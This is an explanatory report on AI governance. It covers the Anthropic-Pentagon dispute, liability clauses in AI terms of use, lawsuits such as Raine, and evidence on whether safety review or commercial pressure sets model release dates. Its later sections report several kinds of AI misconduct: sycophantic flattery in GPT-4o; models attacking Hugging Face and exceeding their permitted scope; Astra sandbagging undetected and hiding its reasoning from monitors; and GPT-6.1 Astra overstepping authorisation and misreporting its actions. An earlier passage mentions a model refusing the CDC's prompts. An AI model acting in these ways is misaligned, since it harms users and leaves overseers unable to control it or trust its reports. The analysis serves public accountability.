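On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

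In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations against Anthropic on 26 March. About two weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 27 August, Lin struck down the first designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

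The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that would not allow these uses. The majority also accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. That concern is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a model in military use. But a model can refuse a task because of its training, without any action by the company. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the public version of Claude refused some of its prompts. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department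 of War* (2026).

Both lawsuits concern the government's power to act against a supplier, so neither will decide whether a court would hold the government to a usage policy it had accepted. Anthropic would also have trouble finding out about a violation, because it could do little more than ask, and asking was risky. A memorandum justifying the designation complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. This referred to one executive's remark to a software supplier. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the department that he had no objection.

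Because of the two limits, the department stated openly, before any harm occurred, that it wanted no restrictions beyond the law, and a public argument followed. But Anthropic could withhold only its own model. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If the Washington ruling stands, the next developer to consider a similar limit will know roughly how much business it could lose.

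## Who bears the loss when something goes wrong

When a usage policy fails to prevent harm, the victim bears the loss unless a law or a contract makes someone else pay. AI companies write their terms of use to minimize their own share of that loss. The terms protect a company much better against legal action by its own users than by other people or governments, and some laws override parts of them.

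### What the terms contain

The largest survey of these terms, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), covers 86 tools, from ChatGPT to small image generators. Newman and Sawicki combined a list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of tools its clients wanted to follow. They dropped tools that did not rely on public terms and a few that sold computing infrastructure instead of a finished product. Their assistants saved the terms between January and May 2025. At least two people read each set, and the two professors settled any differences.

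| Clause | Tools (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Rules out whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Makes the user cover the company's losses | 75 | 87.2% |
| Tries to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Caps or fixes damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Sends disputes to arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
| Bars class actions | 44 | 51.2% |
| Makes the company cover a user's copyright losses | 2 | 2.3% |

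Arbitration clauses and class-action bans are less common in the terms for AI tools than elsewhere online. An earlier study of 100 companies in other industries found arbitration clauses in 66% of terms and class-action bans in 65%. Newman and Sawicki give figures of 51% and 47% for AI tools in a footnote, but their own counts produce the slightly higher ones in the table. Many of the arbitration clauses have exceptions, and 31 of the 47 tools let users go to small claims court.

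Even a user who gets to court may recover little. Of the 72 tools that cap or fix damages, 41 base the amount on both what the user paid and a fixed sum, for example by taking whichever is greater. Another 24 limit damages to what the user paid, so someone on a free version would get nothing. The remaining seven set a fixed sum between $50 and $500.

These counts weight every tool equally, so an obscure image editor counts as much as ChatGPT. The figure for negligence may also be too high, because it includes terms under which people use the service at their own risk, which a judge might read as a warning rather than a promise not to sue.

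Pandit and colleagues studied fewer services in more detail, from the perspective of a consumer in the European Union. They used 59 questions to analyse the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, covering 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people answered the questions for each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms resolved their 86 disagreements. None of the six companies promised accurate answers or a stable service. All six made users responsible for both their prompts and the model's output, and none accepted liability for the output.

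It usually makes sense to place a loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. That is often the AI company, because it chose the training data, built the filters and wrote the hidden instructions that accompany every prompt. Pandit and colleagues point out that users can only change their prompts and hope for the best, and that none of the six companies gives them guidance on how to meet the responsibility it assigns them. Five of the six also forbid users from reverse engineering the service.

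Users can check an answer before they act on it, and sometimes this is the easiest precaution anyone can take. Someone who asks for a summary of an email can compare the two in a minute. Checking is much harder for someone who asks what a clause in a lease means, because people ask that when they cannot judge the answer themselves. If an agent has already deleted a file, the user has lost the chance to check before the action takes effect.

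Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, looked at 13 services between January and March 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. In every one, the user bore the risk that an output infringed someone's copyright. Midjourney, an image generator, warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". At the time, OpenAI also required ChatGPT's users to cover its losses. It now requires this only of businesses and organisations.

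### A claim by a paying subscriber

Suppose a photographer asks an AI agent to tidy her archive and the agent deletes three years of work. She pays a specialist $3,000 to recover some of it and loses $9,000 in sales, a total loss of $12,000. Her claim would depend on the wording of the provider's consumer terms, which in this example are those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

She first needs a legal reason why the company should pay. Neither company promised that the agent would work properly, so she will struggle to show a broken promise and will probably argue negligence. Anthropic's liability limits expressly cover negligence. OpenAI caps its liability "under these Terms" and does not mention negligence there, so her lawyer could argue that the cap applies only to claims based on the contract, though a court might not agree.

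OpenAI's exclusion of lost profits and lost data could cover nearly everything that happened to her. Anthropic excludes damages of every kind, including direct ones, so its liability cap seems to be a fallback for places where the law does not let it exclude everything.

If part of her claim survives, the cap limits her recovery to twelve months of fees at OpenAI or six at Anthropic, or to $100 if that is more. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Sued for Fraud* gives the two higher prices below as those of Anthropic's Claude Max plans.

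| Subscription | Most she could recover under OpenAI's formula | Most she could recover under Anthropic's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Free version | $100 | $100 |
| $20 a month for three months | $100 | $100 |
| $100 a month for a year | $1,200 | $600 |
| $200 a month for a year | $2,400 | $1,200 |

Even on the most expensive plan, she would recover at most 20% of her loss from OpenAI and 10% from Anthropic. Each cap covers all of a user's claims combined, so the limit would not double if the agent wiped a second archive the following week.

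The cap is a bigger obstacle than the procedure. A user with a dispute against OpenAI can usually have the hearing by video, and the company won't ask for its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. She can also go to small claims court. But a lawyer charging $400 an hour would use up $2,400 in six hours, so she would probably have to argue the case herself.

People with small losses normally get around this problem by suing together. But if the same fault hit 10,000 of OpenAI's users, each would have to bring a separate claim. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50, so 10,000 claims would need at least 200 batches. Anthropic's consumer terms don't ban class actions, and IBTimes UK describes a customer's proposed class action in California that accuses the company of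 overstating how much use its Max subscribers would get.

Arbitration also keeps accidents out of public view. Newman and Sawicki found that 13 of the 86 tools require disputes to stay confidential, and they worry that judges and legislators will never learn of problems that arbitrators settle in private. Other developers, who could learn from a rival's mistakes, may not hear of them either. Pandit and colleagues found that the terms of Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, include a related clause forbidding customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires them to.

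Companies have an argument for capping their liability. Anthropic tells its users that it would not offer the service on these terms without the caps, and a firm that charges $20 a month can hardly promise to cover losses of any size. The strength of this argument depends on how often things go wrong. If one subscriber in 10,000 lost $12,000 each year, full compensation would cost only $1.20 a year per subscriber. If one in 100 did, it would cost $120, or half of what a $20 subscriber pays in a year. People who expected full compensation might also take less care, such as by not keeping a second copy of their photographs.

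A cap of several thousand dollars would address most of these concerns and still give the company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. With a $100 cap, the company has almost no reason to prevent them, apart from protecting its reputation and keeping customers. The caps therefore weaken the financial case for delaying a release, such as the four-week delay in the earlier example.

### What business customers get

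OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a separate contract for companies that build on its models or buy ChatGPT for their staff, include a promise to defend those customers against copyright claims. The promise, called Copyright Shield, received favourable press in 2023. Newman and Sawicki think the publicity misled ordinary users, who do not get this protection. In the terms they examined for 86 tools, only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot offered it.

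American copyright law allows damages of up to $30,000 for each work, even if the infringement was innocent. If a tool produced ten infringing images for one user, a jury could order the company to pay $300,000. For most of the 75 tools with an indemnity clause, the company could then demand that money from the user.

Newman and Sawicki acknowledge that a healthy company would have little to gain from bankrupting its own subscribers. They counter that the American record industry sued individual listeners in the 2000s and won $1.92 million from one of them over 24 songs, but the comparison is weak because those listeners were not the record companies' subscribers. Their bankruptcy scenario is more convincing. If copyright lawsuits bankrupted an AI company, a trustee would take over, with a duty to collect money for the creditors and no reason to keep former users happy.

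According to Treude, OpenAI will not indemnify a business customer that "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This is one of the few financial clauses that could encourage care before harm occurs, because a business that switches off the filters to save time loses its protection. But the indemnity covers intellectual property, not injuries, so a clinic whose chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice could not use it.

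OpenAI also excludes beta services, which are early versions it is still testing. Customers who try the newest features therefore take on the most risk, when the company knows least about what might go wrong.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive in a San Francisco court that August. They claimed that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI had been negligent and had failed to warn people of its dangers. According to their complaint, the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October they also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards in the months before his death.

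In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that Adam had broken the terms of use, which required him, as a user under 18, to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also cited the clause in which users agree that they rely on the output at their own risk, and said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in exactly the way the company had programmed it to behave.

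A user's breach of the terms of use does not by itself defeat a product defect claim. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that forbids self-harm in its usage policy and trains its model to respond to suicidal users can hardly argue that it did not foresee such use, so the policy may help the plaintiff's case.

The breach could still reduce the damages, because a California jury may take the victim's conduct into account. If the jury set the loss at $10 million and attributed 30% of the fault to the user, the company might still owe $7 million. A liability cap, if it applied to the same claim, would reduce the sum to $100 or a few hundred dollars. The amount OpenAI owes could therefore depend heavily on whether it uses its terms as evidence of what the user did or as a contract that limits its liability.

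The terms are especially weak as a contract when the user is a child. California's Family Code lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die. OpenAI accepts users as young as 13, so this could affect many other claims.

California's Civil Code voids any contract that exempts someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a dispute between two food companies, the state's supreme court held that the rule also applies to clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. OpenAI and Anthropic chose California law for their terms. The claim that OpenAI weakened its safeguards on purpose therefore matters, because a finding of wilful injury would remove the protection of the waiver and the cap on damages.

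Californian courts often enforce the waivers of liability for ordinary negligence that people sign at gyms and ski resorts, but they have refused to enforce one that a hospital required of its patients, because the public depends on hospitals. A chatbot is hard to place between the two because it may help one person write limericks and talk another through a crisis. In August 2026 Newman and Sawicki still considered it unclear whether courts would enforce the broadest disclaimers, in which an AI company rejects all liability for what happens when someone uses its tool.

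On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and the others allege harm to users' mental health.

### People who never accepted the terms

A chatbot can harm people who have never used one. A liability cap or arbitration clause in the terms of use does not bind them, but they often have a harder claim to prove. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

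Neither argument involves the terms of use. American law does not generally make one person responsible for another's crime, so the victim has to show why the company should have acted. OpenAI took much the same position over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where it had at least closed the account and discussed calling the police. A victim whose attacker OpenAI had never flagged has less to support such a claim.

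A user's relatives may never have accepted the terms themselves, but the terms might still defeat their claims. After fatal sports accidents, California courts have sometimes held that a waiver signed by the person who died barred the family's negligence claim. An AI company could try the same argument, though it would be weaker if the user was a child, for the reason given above.

Warnings in the terms can also help a company against a claim by someone who never agreed to them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, in part because the journalist had seen repeated warnings about false answers, including in the terms, and had not believed the story. The court treated the warnings as evidence of how a reasonable reader would understand the output, not as a contract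 binding the host. Because the claim concerned his reputation, the ruling offers little guidance on physical injury, where a warning to the user may not help the person who gets hurt.

Even when a third party wins a claim against Anthropic, the indemnity can require the user to reimburse the company. Few individual users could pay a large award, so in practice much of the loss would stay with Anthropic, but a medium-sized business with insurance might have to pay all of it.

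Terms of use do not bind governments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

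A user's agreement to arbitrate does not take away a state's right to sue. In a similar case, *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency seek compensation for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency was not a party to that agreement. State lawyers can therefore argue in open court about matters that many users would have to take to private arbitration.

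In these cases the terms may even count against OpenAI. Its contract tells users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts or in place of professional advice. If its advertising to parents was more reassuring, the states can use the difference as evidence that OpenAI misled parents. OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the risks, but that reply is weak if hardly anyone reads the disclosure. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

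State lawsuits can only partly replace claims by users. Attorneys general have small staffs and many other duties, and their priorities change with elections. In competition law, which Newman and Sawicki use as a comparison, private plaintiffs file hundreds of cases in a typical year while federal agencies bring a few dozen at most. A state may also win penalties or changes to a product without getting much money to the people who were harmed.

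### Laws that override the contract

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive gives consumers some protection from one-sided contracts. A term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, although the rest of the contract normally remains in force. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, starting with those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury.

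Pandit and colleagues compared the six services with other entries on this list. One covers limits on consumers' rights when a service performs badly, which may include the companies' refusal to promise any level of quality. Another covers changing a service without a valid reason, and all six companies allow themselves to change theirs without notice. A third covers letting the company alone decide whether its service meets the contract. A subscriber who thinks a model has become worse has no agreed standard to judge it by.

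These are the researchers' own legal judgements, and only a court can settle whether they are right. Their strongest example is DeepSeek, whose terms apply Chinese law wherever the consumer lives. They consider this clause plainly unfair because it would force a European customer to bring a case in China. The other five companies accept that the consumer's local law applies.

Several of the terms leave consumers in doubt by limiting liability only as far as the law permits, without explaining how far that is. A seriously injured customer in Dublin may see a $100 cap and give up on a claim, not knowing that the cap cannot apply to such an injury. Edwards and colleagues similarly thought the 2023 terms might be partly invalid in many countries, but someone would still have to pay for a lawsuit to prove it.

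The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not negligence. Article 15 forbids companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so a $100 liability cap in the terms of use would have no effect on such a claim. The previous directive, from 1985, contained the same prohibition, but it was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software.

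The new directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can make the same presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. These rules address much of the difficulty a claimant would face in proving negligence against an AI company.

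The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for work at all. The photographer in the earlier example could not claim for her professional archive under the directive, even if she lived in Berlin. If the agent had destroyed her family photographs instead, she could claim the full cost of recovering them. Someone who lost money because a chatbot gave bad investment advice could not claim under the directive.

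Two uncertainties could matter a good deal for chatbots. The first is whether the directive covers harmful answers, because its preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A company may argue that a harmful answer is information, while the victim argues that software which produces such answers is defective. The second is which models the new rules cover. A model that reached the European market before 9 December stays under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies it, and developers often modify their models. National parliaments also have to write the directive into their own law, and some are usually late.

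The United States has nothing comparable at the federal level. A bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced in July 2025 would let people sue over the misuse of their data and would void arbitration clauses and class-action bans in those cases. As Newman and Sawicki point out, it would leave the other clauses in force. Users could sue together but might still recover no more than $100 each. The Future of Life Institute's template for state legislatures would void more of the contract, but only for catastrophes.

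Newman and Sawicki would prefer a law that covers the whole set of clauses, because a company that loses one can rely on the others. They also favor fining companies that use terms the law has already voided. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts, and workers who did not know the law obeyed them. An AI company has the same incentive to keep an unenforceable liability cap in its terms, because including it costs nothing and some injured users will believe it.

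## Whether safety review or commercial pressure sets release dates

When the terms of use limit a subscriber's claim to a few hundred dollars, a developer has little financial reason to hold back a faulty product, so the reason has to come from its safety review. The leading developers say they release a model only when their reviews support it. Critics, including several former employees, think company leaders choose the release date for commercial reasons and testers do what they can before then.

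### What each explanation predicts

If safety review sets the release date, a bad test result delays the release, and testing lasts as long as the findings require, even if a rival is launching next week. If commercial pressure sets it, leaders choose the date first and shorten testing to fit. They respond to a bad result by adding a caveat to the documentation or promising to fix the problem later. Delays would still happen, but mostly because the product was not good enough to sell or because waiting would do little commercial harm.

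When a model passes its tests and comes out on time, either safety review or commercial pressure could have set the date, so we can't learn from most releases which one did. The cases where a test went badly or the testers ran out of time are more useful. Companies have the least reason to publicise these cases, so it matters a lot who is describing them.

A company's admission of its own mistake is usually the most reliable evidence. Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, although witnesses can misremember and lawyers choose the questions. Leaks come from insiders whom journalists do not name and who may have seen only part of what happened. An allegation is an accusation made openly but not proved. A company's statement in its own favour deserves about as much caution as an allegation against it.

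### Launches from 2022 to 2025

According to a leak that the New York Times published in February 2023, OpenAI's leaders worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and in mid-November 2022 they told staff to revive one the company had shelved. OpenAI released it as ChatGPT 13 days later, on 30 November. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, said in 2024 that the directors had no warning and learned of it from Twitter.

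A board cannot use its formal powers to stop a launch it does not know about. Toner was not a neutral witness, however, because she had voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. OpenAI might also reasonably have thought of the chatbot as a minor release, because developers had had access to similar models for months.

Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company said it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid starting a race. That explanation makes the company look good, but the delay probably hurt it commercially, because ChatGPT became the best-known product in the field in the meantime. The delay did not prevent a race either. OpenAI reportedly launched ChatGPT because it feared that another company was about to release a chatbot.

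In *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had tried out a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to follow its procedures reliably before the stakes rose. Microsoft denied the story in 2024, then admitted it.

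Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the same board's review. She said his claim was untrue.

Both witnesses described attempts to bypass a review, which supports the commercial explanation more directly than a complaint about short deadlines would. But Murati now runs a competing company, and Musk, who brought the case, owns another, xAI. Campbell conceded under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. The trial was about OpenAI's purpose and structure, so the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had skipped a safety review.

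The clearest report of a fixed date concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, based on leaks, that leaders had set the date in advance and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The testers had about a week to test the model. An anonymous member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests were sufficient but conceded that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

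The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that some safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI stood by its decision to release the model. If the leak is accurate, another week or two of testing might have revealed the problem before the release.

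In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. One GPT-4 tester recalled having six months and finding some dangerous abilities only after two. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, five days after the article appeared.

OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the company had struck a good balance. This is partly convincing, because a computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model overnight, and experienced testers know from earlier models where to look in a new one. But if an ability takes two months of patient probing to find, a week of testing will miss it, even with automation.

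### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts. The company has admitted that it gave more weight to signs that the update was popular. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Developers improve a finished model partly by having it produce answers and rewarding the better ones. OpenAI calculated the reward from several sources, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had weakened the influence of the main source, which had been keeping flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse in some cases. Each change had looked helpful when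 staff tested it separately.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and had experts talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated scores looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

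None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so a few expert testers who were uneasy about a popular update had no score to support their impression. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The New York Times reported in November 2025, based on interviews with employees, that the version OpenAI chose had also made users more likely to come back each day. Daily return matters to any company selling subscriptions. The newspaper also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too eager to keep conversations going. These details were leaked, and OpenAI's own account mentions only that people liked the new version.

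A/B tests are poorly suited to finding rare but serious harms. Suppose 100,000 people try an update that slightly pleases nearly all of them but encourages a dangerous delusion in one in 1,000. The average rating rises, and the 100 people harmed hardly affect it. They may even rate the model highly. At the same rate, the update would harm 500,000 of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

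OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

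This admission is better evidence than most of the leaks, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a dispute that it had decided wrongly. It does not describe a rushed release, and nobody seems to have timed the release around a rival's conference. Commercial pressure may have worked less directly, by influencing which evidence the company trusted. A company that treats users' enthusiasm as proof of quality can complete its full review and still approve any product that sells well.

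### Late reports and other delays

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model, about six pages long, on 16 April. For those 22 days, anyone could use the model without being able to read the results of Google's tests. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the release was experimental. Sixty British politicians later alleged that the company had broken a promise of openness it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

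The late report does not prove that the testing was late, since Google may have finished every test in March and been slow to write them up. But the delay suggests that the release had a firmer deadline than the report. Calling the product "experimental" is a weak defence, because Google was offering it to ordinary users within days.

xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called the company's practices reckless. They worked for its competitors, but the two dates are a matter of public record.

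Some delays have little to do with safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025, again based on leaks, that Meta had postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Engineers doubted it was enough of an improvement to justify a release. A company will hold back a disappointing product for commercial reasons, so a missed date is evidence of safety review only if a safety test caused it.

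OpenAI cited safety when it postponed its first open-weight model in several years. Altman announced in July 2025 that the company needed time for more tests and did not know how long they would take. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". In the following weeks, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's High threshold. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after the announcement.

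This looks like review working as it should. The company postponed its planned release because it found more to check, then published what it did with the extra time. But the model was free, so the delay cost much less than it would have for a product with paying customers.

Governments can also decide when people can use a model, whatever the company's safety review or sales plan says. On 12 June 2026 the US administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had already judged ready. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, described the process as a "black-box" and warned that sudden interruptions could push customers towards Chinese models.

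### GPT-6 Astra: released

Outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, because the company had never announced a release date. When OpenAI disclosed the slowdown on 7 August 2026, a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. The same week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

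OpenAI's delay of Astra may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The delay was also potentially expensive. A few days before OpenAI's further announcement on 18 August, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that follows only its commercial interest would not normally let a rival get ahead at such a time.

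By 10 August, OpenAI had made clear that it would eventually release Astra, so the remaining questions were apparently when to release it and with what protections. Its review could therefore delay the release but apparently not prevent it, which is less power than the word "review" suggests.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative with a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best. This is only weak evidence that commercial pressure set the date, because large developers now release models so often that almost any week would have put Astra next to another company's launch.

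Astra did better on some tests than on others. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, so the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

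Astra did worse on monitorability, which is how well people or software can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and that when testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected by the monitors. Some outside experts suspected that the model's design was the cause. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, described reports that Astra used "recurrent depth", a method that lets a model do more of its thinking in unreadable internal calculations. The method is also more efficient, which would make it commercially attractive. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable.

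OpenAI argued that training a model to behave well matters most and that monitoring is an additional protection. But the two are not independent, because the better a model is at hiding what it does, the less its good behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

Two senators took this up within a week. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent Altman a letter alleging that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its models' earlier failures and that changes to Astra had made it "less auditable and more prone to deception". OpenAI's own documents support the claim that Astra is harder to audit, at least through its written reasoning. They contradict the claim that it is more prone to deception, because the company found Astra better behaved overall, but that finding comes from the tests that Blumenthal wanted outsiders to check.

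Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI the next day. According to a summary by the Chinese business site TMTPost, he asked what risk standard the company had used to approve Astra, whether it had evaluated the model with US government agencies, and whether there had been similar incidents since the Hugging Face attack and another involving a German website. He called on OpenAI to give technical information to three federal agencies and to reply by 17 September. He wrote that the company should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that people could monitor them well enough for safety.

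Van Hollen was right to ask about the standard, because OpenAI had promised to reduce the risk "sufficiently" without saying how much was enough. Without a standard, nobody can tell whether Astra passed comfortably, barely, or because the company adjusted its expectations. OpenAI's public reply to the senators, reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), was about its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

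The same article described the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon alleged that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His allegation is worth taking seriously because he worked at both, but it does not establish how either company chose any particular release date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

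GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety review sets release dates. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and how it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

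When an agent exceeds its instructions and doesn't report it, the two faults make each other worse. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a meeting room, and the agent finds the room taken and cancels somebody else's booking. The agent has exceeded its instructions, but the manager could undo the cancellation if the agent reported it honestly. If the agent reports only that it has booked the room, nobody knows there is anything to undo. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) similarly described a model that went beyond its instructions and did not check back for further ones.

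The fault was closely related to what OpenAI hoped to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated*, wrote that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain's explanation was that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are there to stop the agent.

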